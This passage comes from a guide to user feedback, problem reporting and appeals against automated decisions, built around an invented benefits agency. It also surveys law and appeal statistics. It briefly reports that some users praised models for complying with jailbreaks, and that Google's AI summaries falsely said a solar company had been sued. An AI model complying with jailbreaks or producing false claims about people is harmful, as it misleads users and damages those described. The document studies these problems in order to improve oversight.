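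More people give ratings than write comments because a rating takes one tap, but a rating conveys very little. A thumbs-down on an answer about appeal deadlines may mean that the answer was wrong or too long, or that the user dislikes the deadline. Written comments can explain the problem, but somebody has to read them. The usual compromise is to record the rating at once and then offer an optional form.

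Fixed categories help staff sort reports and show people what kinds of problem the organisation wants to hear about. The products in the study always had categories for the quality of an answer but only sometimes for bias or harm. Customers thought eight categories was reasonable, and several wanted "Other" at the end. The wording of the categories caused more trouble than the number. Real products used labels such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and customers doubted that they could judge whether something was a "Privacy issue". A label such as "It showed someone else's details" is better, because the claimant only has to describe what she saw.

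A model could suggest a category, but this can make reports worse. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. An assistant that suggested one legal category, with a reason, sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the explanations people wrote and sometimes made them worse. When the AI's advice contained errors, people chose more accurately with an assistant that gave arguments for and against several categories. The agency can avoid the problem by letting claimants describe the fault in their own words and using a model to sort the reports afterwards.

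### A report form, field by field

This form is for the agency's chatbot. A claimant can send it after filling in either of the first two fields, and the rest is optional.

| Field | What the claimant sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "What went wrong? Tick all that apply." Wrong information; left out something important; did not understand me; hard to follow; unfair or offensive; showed someone else's details; technical fault; something else | Staff can group reports and find urgent ones |
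| Details | "Tell us what happened. What do you think the right answer is? It's fine if you're not sure." | Staff know what to check |
| Consequences | "Have you done or missed anything because of this answer?" Yes; no; not sure | Staff can find people who need help now |
| Person concerned | "Who is this about?" Me; someone I'm helping; nobody in particular | Relatives and advisers can report too |
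| Conversation | The question and answer in full, with buttons to add earlier messages or remove text | The claimant sees what staff will see |
| Reuse | An unticked box: "You may keep this conversation, without my name, to test the chatbot" | Claimants can report a fault without agreeing to anything else |
| Contact | "How can we reach you?" Phone, email or post, and preferred language | Staff can ask questions and send the result |
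| Technical record | "We will also send the time, the chatbot's version and the documents it used" | Staff can reproduce the fault |

Some of this wording avoids mistakes that Frik and colleagues observed. The customers they studied often failed to realise that they could choose several categories, which is why the wording includes "tick all that apply". Some thought a text box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems outside the listed categories. Customers also took a box two or three lines high as a sign that the company wanted a short answer.

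The law sometimes requires more. Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, someone notifying an online platform of illegal content must give reasons, a web address, their identity and a statement of good faith. Those requirements suit an accusation about another person's post, but an agency asking about its own chatbot's mistakes doesn't need to know who found them. A claimant who fears losing her benefits may not report them if she has to give her name.

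### Consent and the technical record

Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined did not show who would see the feedback or what data would be sent with it. Some sent the rating before showing any privacy notice. Only two of the 13 customers mentioned that the company might collect data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history.

A conversation about benefits may include a diagnosis or a partner's earnings, so the agency should attach only the exchange being reported unless the claimant adds more. The form should name the chatbot's vendor if the vendor will receive the report. Claimants should be able to send the report without the conversation, since staff can ask the chatbot the question themselves. Some customers valued the privacy of a switch that withheld their user ID, a few doubted that it would work, and others assumed that it was for requesting a reply.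 The label "Send without my name (we won't be able to reply)" would be clearer.

Staff also need a technical record, because a chatbot's answers vary. For each report, the system should store:

- the exact question and answer, with the time and language;
- the model's name and version, and any settings that affect how much its answers vary;
- the version of the agency's own instructions to the model;
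- the documents that the chatbot retrieved before answering.

Suppose a claimant reports that the chatbot told her she had 60 days to appeal. The record shows that the chatbot drew on an old leaflet, which staff then withdraw. Without the record, an employee might ask the chatbot the same question, get the correct answer of 30 days and close the report.

The system should collect this record automatically. Most customers in the eBay study thought screenshots could be useful, but many said they probably wouldn't send one. For a complaint about the scoring model, staff need only the claim number to look up the score, the model's version and the data it used.

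### OpenAI's reporting routes

OpenAI's help page on reporting content, as it stood in July 2026, shows how complicated these routes can become. To report an answer in ChatGPT as unsafe or illegal, a user taps thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) each have their own route, and the steps for shared conversations and GPTs differ between iPhones, Android phones and the web. ChatGPT Sites have no reporting option inside the product, so people must use a separate web form, which also accepts reports about conversations, shared links, GPTs and forum posts.

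The web form is the best part of this arrangement because it covers most of these cases in one place. The thumbs-down route is weaker because it requires people with serious concerns to click the same icon that some of the eBay customers passed over in that situation. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reports and may add filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. It mentions no acknowledgement or deadline on the page, so someone who reports a dangerous answer can't tell from it when, or whether, to expect a reply.

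### Who reports and who does not

For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about giving feedback in May 2023, about six months after the product's launch. Of these users, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29% had written a comment. Of the motives listed, the most common among the 152 people who had written comments was contributing to AI development, and the least common was raising a social or ethical concern. Only 11.2% of these commenters had heard back from OpenAI, but the vast majority of those who did were satisfied with the response.

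The researchers acknowledge that these percentages do not describe ChatGPT users in general. They recruited people through AI forums, their own social media accounts and a paid panel, which they screened with a question about submitting feedback, so the sample probably greatly overrepresents people who give feedback. The preference for tapping over writing is more likely to hold among other users. Cooper and Zafiroglu think the interface's design steered people towards comments on performance and away from ethical concerns. That is plausible, but they had no other interface to compare it with, and early users may have cared more about performance.

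Daily users were somewhat more likely to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had already worked with AI tools were more likely to write comments. Among 78 respondents who had not used any of the feedback features, 34.6% said they did not know about them, which was the most common reason. The features also excluded people who were affected by ChatGPT but did not use it.

At the benefits agency, that rule would exclude a claimant whom the scoring model had marked down but who had never opened the chatbot. Every decision letter should therefore give a short web address and a phone number for reporting problems, and offices should have paper copies of the form. Nobody should need an account to report a problem. Staff who answer the phones should fill in the same form for callers, so that all reports go to one place.

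Everyone who reports should get an acknowledgement, on screen and by their chosen contact method. For example:

> Thank you. Your reference is 4071. A member of staff will read your report within three working days. **This report is not an appeal.** If we have refused your claim, you can appeal within 30 days of the date on your letter.

The sentence in bold matters most, because a claimant who thinks she has already appealed may let the deadline pass. The agency should promise three days only if it has the staff to keep that promise.

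### Why feedback is often too vague to use

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, studied how people correct a chatbot during a conversation. That differs from reporting a fault to the organisation behind it, but some of the difficulties are the same. They interviewed 16 people, 5 of whom had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks, and identified four barriers to good feedback:

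- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of what the user wants, and the user starts again or gives up.
- **Verifiability.** The user can't easily check whether an answer is true or whether the chatbot has acted on a correction.
- **Communication.** The user struggles to put the fault into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask what they mean.
- **Informativeness.** The user gives too little detail, often just repeating the request, because explaining takes effort.

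The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with tools to overcome these barriers. Users could attach comments to particular passages, compare answers side by side and get advice on a message before sending it. They could also open a panel where the model asked questions to make a vague complaint more precise. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

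| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length of a feedback message, in characters | 242 | 585 |

Some of the extra length may be text that the interface quoted automatically when someone commented on a passage. The better feedback did not significantly raise participants' ratings of the finished writing or of their own productivity. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. The participants came from technology companies and universities, and a claimant facing eviction would probably have less patience. The agency could adopt the cheapest of these tools and let claimants highlight the sentence they think is wrong. It could also ask one follow-up question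 when a claimant writes only "wrong answer".

### Feedback in the conversation itself

People give explicit feedback on purpose, for example by pressing thumbs-down. An organisation infers implicit feedback from their behaviour, such as asking the same question twice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the reactions users type during a conversation into five categories. They read 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 such reactions in 77 of them. The examples below are invented.

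| Category | What a claimant might type | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I meant how long do I have to *appeal*?" | 37 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, my letter says 30 days" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Is that from the date on the letter?" | 24 |
| Gives positive feedback | "Great, thank you" | 9 |

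Don-Yehiya and colleagues call these reactions "naturally occurring feedback" because users give them spontaneously. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the same categories but calls the feedback implicit. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition and the sample. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, compared with about a third of the 223 conversations.

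Finding such reactions automatically is also difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the conversations they had already labelled. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 contained feedback, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Liu and colleagues used a different model and better instructions on a fully labelled set. That model was right about 61% of what it flagged but found only 36% of the feedback. Today's models would probably do better, but an agency should still test any classifier against a few hundred conversations that its staff have labelled.

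Even a perfect classifier would not show whether the chatbot's answers were correct, because a misinformed claimant may well type "thank you". Liu and colleagues also found that some people praised models for complying with improper requests, including jailbreaks, which is one reason to be cautious about training on praise. Implicit feedback is most useful for choosing which conversations staff should read. People who never pressed a button have not chosen to share anything, so the chatbot should open with a notice that staff may read conversations.

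### What the number of reports shows

In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of feedback, 50,378,766 items in all, from six services on WeChat, a Chinese platform with over a billion users. The share their classifier labelled as fault reports ranged from 10.94% for the workplace service to 66.54% for the main messaging app. The rest were questions, suggestions and remarks unrelated to the service. These shares are rough, because the classifier counted about a third of all items as fault reports, while the researchers found 55% when they read 10,000 random items themselves.

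The main app made people choose a category, step by step, before they could write anything. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this discouraged irrelevant messages. It may also have discouraged people with real faults to report, but the study did not test either effect by comparing two versions of the same form. Staff at a benefits agency should also pass on questions such as "When will I be paid?", which are not about the chatbot's faults but still need an answer.

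The number of reports about a problem is an unreliable guide to its severity. More severe problems generally drew more reports, but one problem at the second-highest of five severity levels drew only 15 reports, while one at the lowest level drew 10,500. Long or angry messages were also generally unreliable signs of a severe problem.

The number of reports can be far from the number of faults. To use invented figures, suppose the agency's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers in a year, at six to seven per conversation.

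1. If 2% of the answers are faulty, there are 20,000 faulty answers.
2. Users notice a quarter of these, or 5,000.
3. They report 4% of the faults they notice, which produces 200 true reports.
4. They also mistakenly report 0.05% of the 980,000 good answers, which adds 490 reports.

The agency receives 690 reports, of which 200, or 29%, are right. There are 100 faulty answers for every true report. More generally, if *f* is the share of answers that are faulty, *n* the share of faults that users notice, *r* the share of noticed faults that they report and *m* the rate of mistaken reports, then:

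share of reports that are right = *fnr* / (*fnr* + (1−*f*)*m*)

faulty answers per true report = 1 / (*nr*)

Reports are worth reading even when seven in ten are mistaken. A reported answer is more than 14 times as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, and 690 reports a year is only about 13 a week. Mistaken reports can also be useful. If many people report the correct 30-day deadline as an error, another page or letter may give a different one.

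The agency can't use the number of reports to compare different kinds of fault. Suppose 1,000 answers are garbled and 10,000 give a wrong deadline. If users notice 90% of the garbled answers but only 5% of the wrong deadlines, and report 4% of what they notice, the agency will get 36 reports of garbled answers and 20 of wrong deadlines. The wrong deadlines produce fewer reports even though they are ten times as common and far more harmful.

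A fall in reports is also hard to interpret. If a vendor's update makes wrong answers more convincing, so that users notice one in eight instead of one in four, true reports will fall from 200 to 100 even though the chatbot is wrong just as often. Moving the button into a menu could have the same effect. To find out how often the chatbot is wrong, someone who knows the rules has to grade a random sample of its answers. If 2% of all answers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 wrong ones, enough to estimate the rate at roughly 1% to 3%.

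## Letting people appeal against automated decisions

Someone whose claim an agency has wrongly refused needs a new decision before her rent is due, but a problem report may take months to improve the system. An appeal has seven parts: notice that a model was involved, reasons, a chance to submit facts, review by someone who can reverse the decision, a deadline, a remedy, and a record that reaches the model's owners. A failure in any part can make the others useless, so even a good reviewer can't help a claimant who doesn't know she can appeal.

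### From the refusal letter to the model's owners

The first three steps depend heavily on the refusal letter. The invented benefits agency might write to a seasonal worker on 15 June as follows:

> We have refused your claim for housing support because we could not confirm that your income stays below the limit. A caseworker decided this after seeing a score from a computer model. The score was low mainly because your monthly wages varied. We used wages of 2,100 for March, 2,050 for April and 640 for May. If a figure is wrong, or these months were unusual for you, please tell us. You can appeal until **15 July** by phone, by post, online or at any office. Someone who took no part in this decision will look at your claim again and can change the decision. We will answer within 20 working days, or within 3 if you may lose your home.

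An organisation fails to give proper notice when it mentions its model only in a privacy policy, or not at all. The agency's decision letter gives the appeal deadline so that people don't have to work it out. To check that its notice works, the agency could phone 20 people it refused last month and ask whether they knew about the model and their right to appeal.

People can't dispute a reason that is too general. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on draft rules in Colorado, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. A claimant who is told only "Your score was insufficient", or given only a list of the kinds of data the agency holds, has nothing to investigate. She can check the three wage figures against her payslips. The letter also has to separate the caseworker's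 reason from the factors behind the model's score. If it gives only those factors, she may use her appeal to answer a point that the caseworker never relied on.

The process for submitting facts often excludes the people who need it. A claimant may have no scanner, or her best evidence may be a phone call from an employer. Anthropic requires banned users to log in to the banned account to reach its appeal form (*Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*), so anyone who can't log in can't use it. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people pursue affordable housing in US cities and land ownership in rural India. They found serious barriers to contesting decisions, which lawyers and charity workers helped people overcome. The agency should therefore let an adviser appeal on a claimant's behalf, and it should pay for some of that advice.

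Review is the step of an appeal most likely to be a formality. A reviewer who sees the same score and the same file, has five minutes, and needs a manager's permission to disagree will probably confirm the refusal. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. The agency can make the task easier by showing the reviewer the claimant's new facts first and the score last, if at all. It can also test for rubber-stamping by including, without telling reviewers, a few old refusals that a panel has already found to be wrong. If reviewers uphold most of those refusals, the appeal process isn't working.

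Both the claimant and the agency need a deadline in an appeal, but organisations tend to set one only for the claimant. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears disputes between social media users and platforms, took between two weeks and three months to issue a decision, and 65 days on average, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A tenant could lose her home in that time. The agency could fast-track urgent cases and make interim payments while it considers an appeal, though it may then have to recover money from people whose appeals fail.

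A remedy should put the claimant where a correct decision would have put her. This includes making the missed payments, correcting the wage record and telling any other office that received the refusal that it was overturned. Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee any of this. In the EU, platforms must engage in good faith with the outside bodies that hear disputes, but they don't have to follow the rulings. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok ended up handling content as one such body, User Rights, had recommended close to 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Some of the writers work for User Rights, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap between platforms.

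Finally, someone has to record why each appeal succeeded. Without that record, caseworkers can reverse the same mistake every week while the analysts who own the model hear nothing about it. A single box marked "reversed" isn't enough, because different causes call for different repairs:

| Why the reviewer reversed the refusal | Who needs to know |
|---|---|
| The model marked down uneven wages, which the rules allow | The analysts who own the model |
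| The agency held the wrong wage figure | The staff who keep the wage records, and the analysts, because the model used the same figure |
| The caseworker misread a rule | The caseworkers' manager |
| The claimant supplied a missing document | The people who design the claim form |
| The claimant's circumstances changed after the refusal | Nobody, since the first decision was right when the caseworker made it |

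The record should also include the score, the model's version and whatever fact changed the reviewer's mind. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use reasoned rulings to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems and retrain their moderators. An auditor can ask the analysts how many reversals they saw last quarter and what they did about them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

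Several laws now entitle people to some of these steps, but few entitle them to all, and two of the American laws do not take effect until next month.

| Law | What a person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest certain fully automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
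| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to a regulator that someone has broken the act | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but related rules come later |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
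| OMB memo M-25-21, for US federal agencies | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Meaningful human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | An opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a human instead | Start 1 January 2027 |

GDPR Article 22 generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand the safeguards in the table. In the third, which is the most likely for a public benefits agency, the authorising law must include its own suitable safeguards.

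In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having a human sign each decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone. That case involved two separate companies, whereas the benefits agency both scores claims and decides them. But if its caseworkers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the agency would be unwise to rely on their signatures.

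In February 2025 the same court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain intelligibly to a person the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data in an automated decision. Providing a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so its exact terms may have changed.

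The AI Act goes further in one respect, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an official summary, describes a right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The right applies to most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits. It does not entitle people to have the decision reversed.

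In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments kept the original date for Articles 85 and 86 but postponed many of the act's rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, including the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them. A claimant can therefore ask for an explanation before the act requires anyone to tell her that such a system is being used.

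Even that right is uncertain for now, because the postponed part also contains the rules that define a high-risk system. Systems already in service when those rules take effect will largely be exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency with an old scoring model could argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, but it would do better to give one anyway.

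A complaint under Article 85 goes to a regulator, which may investigate the system but does not decide the claimant's case. For some systems, that regulator is the EU's AI Office. Under the amendments, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the office can act on such complaints when, for example, the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A national authority would handle a complaint about the benefits agency's scoring model.

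In the UK, by contrast, a 2025 act replaced the general prohibition on fully automated decisions with broader permission, subject to the safeguards in the table. It kept tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having someone rubber-stamp the result.

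In the US, memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls for appeals that don't unnecessarily burden people affected by federal agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI. Unlike the 2024 memo it replaced, it doesn't require agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The memo doesn't bind cities, where older law may matter more. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments, however they had made the decision.

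Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that SB 26-189 repealed and replaced it on 14 May. The state's attorney general published draft rules for the new law in October and said early enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise does not bind the attorney general, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. People who want to appeal worry instead that enforcement will be too weak, because most bad appeal routes result from carelessness rather than intent and may escape enforcement at first.

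California's rules start on the same day but apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A business can avoid offering some opt-outs if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified human who considers what they submit and has authority to overturn the decision. This is one of the clearer legal descriptions of a real review, and public agencies could adopt it without waiting for a law.

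### Recent appeal figures

The largest body of American figures concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government health cover for older and disabled people. Insurers often require patients to get approval before treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The share appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

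*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. People appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A very high overturn rate doesn't show that the system works well, because an insurer that reverses almost every appealed refusal still saves money on the four in five that nobody appeals.

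For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found a lower Medicare Advantage overturn rate of 67%. That figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it doesn't show that first decisions improved. The rate was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason for the difference is that an independent body automatically reviews any refusal that a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds, which may lead insurers to handle appeals more carefully. If so, a high overturn rate partly reflects better review of appeals.

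These figures don't show how often AI was involved, because the inspector general did not separate refusals that relied on an algorithm from those that did not. Half of the nursing-facility requests were handled by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth's parent company, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* states that naviHealth uses an algorithm in authorising care. LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose money when insurers refuse requests. The other insurers and contractors also had most of their refusals reversed, so the figures don't show that AI caused the errors.

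The European Commission reports in *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) that people in the EU filed 165 million appeals with social media platforms in about two years, and that platforms reversed 30% of the contested decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses platforms' own reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on the 45.3 million complaints whose results platforms disclosed. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which could discourage people with good cases from appealing.

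The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion moderation decisions over six months, 43% of them fully automated. These figures don't show what share of appealed decisions were automated, or whether automated decisions were reversed more often than human ones.

Users who lose an appeal to the platform itself can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 and found against the platform in 88% of them. But in 7,378 cases the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, from fewer than 150 cases. Maynard found that outside bodies as a whole ruled against platforms in 85.5% of decided disputes, and wondered whether this was because the cases that reached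 them were stronger or because platforms were lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Default rulings probably also explain much of the high rate.

AI companies reverse account bans far less often. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. Appeals equalled about 3.5% of bans, and 10.6% of appeals succeeded. For the previous six months, the campaign site No AI Lockout quotes company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, a success rate of 3.3%.

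The success rate of appeals roughly tripled while bans rose almost eightfold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more generously, or received different kinds of appeals. It doesn't state what share of bans were automated, how many banned accounts were spam, or whether the bans it reversed were from the same six months. The low success rate is weak evidence that the bans were right.

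### How wrong were the refusals nobody appealed?

An overturn rate covers only people who appealed. They may have had stronger cases than everyone else, or simply more time and better advice.

Suppose a national benefits office refuses 100,000 claims. Claimants appeal 10,000 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 8,000. Assume for now that every reversal marks an error and every upheld refusal was right. The office then knows about 8,000 errors and 2,000 correct refusals, but not whether the other 90,000 refusals were correct. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were correct, to 98%, if none were.

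In general, let *a* be the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. Then:

error rate = *ar* + (1−*a*)*u*

Setting *u* to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible rates. Real appeal figures leave almost as much room:

| Refusals or bans | Share appealed | Share of appeals reversed | Possible error rate |
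|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior approvals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Anthropic account bans, January to June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% to 97% |

These ranges rest on the same assumptions as the example, and for Anthropic also on matching appeals to bans within the same half-year. The extremes are implausible, but the appeal figures alone can't rule them out. Equating an 80% overturn rate with an 80% error rate has no better basis than treating unappealed refusals as correct.

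The way to narrow the range is to draw a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed and review them as carefully as appeals. Suppose reviewers examine 400 and find that 60, or 15%, were wrong. The best estimate of *u* is then 15%, and the overall error rate is 8% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. Allowing for sampling error, with the usual 95% confidence, the range shrinks from 90 percentage points to about 6:

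| Unappealed refusals audited | Share found wrong | Estimated range for the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 8% to 98% |
| 100 | 15% | 15% to 28% |
| 400 | 15% | 18% to 25% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 20% to 23% |

At an hour a case, auditing 400 refusals would take one caseworker about ten weeks. That is little work for an office that refuses 100,000 people. A smaller agency would need nearly as large a sample for the same precision, but it could spread the work over a year and would still learn something from the first 100. If it suspects that the model treats seasonal workers badly, it should draw a separate random sample of them, since a general sample may contain only a handful.

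The audit's reviewers should not know that the sampled claims ended in refusal, so the office should mix in some approved claims. Reviewers should also phone claimants for missing facts, because a reviewer who only rereads the file will repeat any error that came from it. When the audit finds 60 wrongly refused people, the office has to pay them, even though they never appealed. The audit also implies about 13,500 wrong refusals among the 90,000, so the office has to look for the rest.

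A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was an error, however. KFF points out that a refused request may simply have lacked a document. If 3,000 of the 8,000 successful claimants won because they sent something new that the office had clearly asked for the first time, the office's known errors fall to 5,000 and the possible range becomes 5% to 95%. Upheld refusals can also be wrong, especially where reviewers approve them with little scrutiny, so the office should include some of them in the audit. If it can't trust any upheld refusal, the upper limit is 100%.

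### Fairer decisions or only a fairer impression?

Experiments on appeals have mostly measured how fair people think a process is. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against a social network's automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Many of the participants' appeals included objections to automated moderation itself or to inconsistent rules, which a review of one decision could not settle.

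Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They asked 267 people to judge an imagined loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest it. The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made the information seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

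The two results may differ because a loan applicant wants a specific outcome that an appeal can provide, while many social media users objected to the whole system. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. One reason they gave for considering a process fair was that it made a favourable result more likely.

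None of these three studies tested whether a right to contest decisions made them more accurate. A benefits agency could raise its satisfaction scores with a courteous appeals process that never reverses a decision, and Yurrita and colleagues' participants couldn't have noticed, because they were judging a description. The overturn figures are better evidence that appeals correct some individual decisions, but they don't show whether decisions become fairer across a whole population.

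An appeal route can widen a gap between groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agency wrongly refuses 1,000 office workers and 1,000 seasonal workers. If 30% of the office workers and 5% of the seasonal workers appeal, and all of them win, 700 office workers and 950 seasonal workers remain wrongly refused. The system now makes fewer errors but treats the two groups less equally. The agency can reduce that gap by helping more seasonal workers to appeal or, better still, by correcting the model so that they don't need to appeal.

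### Algorithmic recourse

Computer scientists also use "recourse" in a narrower sense. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu use it for a person's ability to get a different result from a fixed model by changing things within their control. The task is to find the cheapest such change:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) over all *a* in *A*(*x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1

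Here *x* is the person's current data, *a* is a change to it, *A*(*x*) is the set of changes the person could make, and *f* is the model, which outputs +1 for approval. Age might affect the score, but nobody can become younger, so *A*(*x*) excludes any decrease in age.

Suppose the invented agency approves claims scoring at least 50 and a claimant scores 46. Each further month of steady wages would add 2 points, and a letter from her landlord would add 5. She could qualify after two more months of steady wages, or in one day with the letter. If the method is set to find the fastest change, it selects the letter. Ustun and colleagues also used the method to check whole populations for people who could make no change that would get them approved.

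The standard technical objection to recommending changes is that a recommended change can fail because altering one fact about a person's life alters others, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) show in *Algorithmic Recourse*. For example, a claimant who takes a second job to make her wages steadier may push her income over the limit. The agency may also have replaced the model by the time she makes the change.

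A more basic problem for someone with grounds to appeal is that the method takes the model's rule as given. Housing support rules allow uneven wages, so a seasonal worker whom the model marks down for them is already eligible. Telling her to find steadier work would be advice on how to satisfy a faulty model. If only a landlord's letter is missing, the agency should ask her for it before refusing the claim.

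## Correcting false or harmful statements by chatbots

A caseworker can correct a wrong wage figure in a claimant's file, and everyone who opens the file afterwards sees the right one. A language model has no such file. It composes each answer afresh, usually with some randomness, using billions of numbers set during training that make some words more likely than others. A false statement about someone may therefore not exist anywhere until the model generates it in answer to a user's question.

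### Why the same error keeps coming back

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is suing Google over AI-written summaries in its search results. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces the answers to several similar searches. According to one answer, the state's attorney general had sued the company in 2022. Another gave the date as March 2024, and a third implied that the company was involved in settlements worth over $300,000. The attorney general had never sued the company. A filter that looked for the exact words of one answer would have missed the others.

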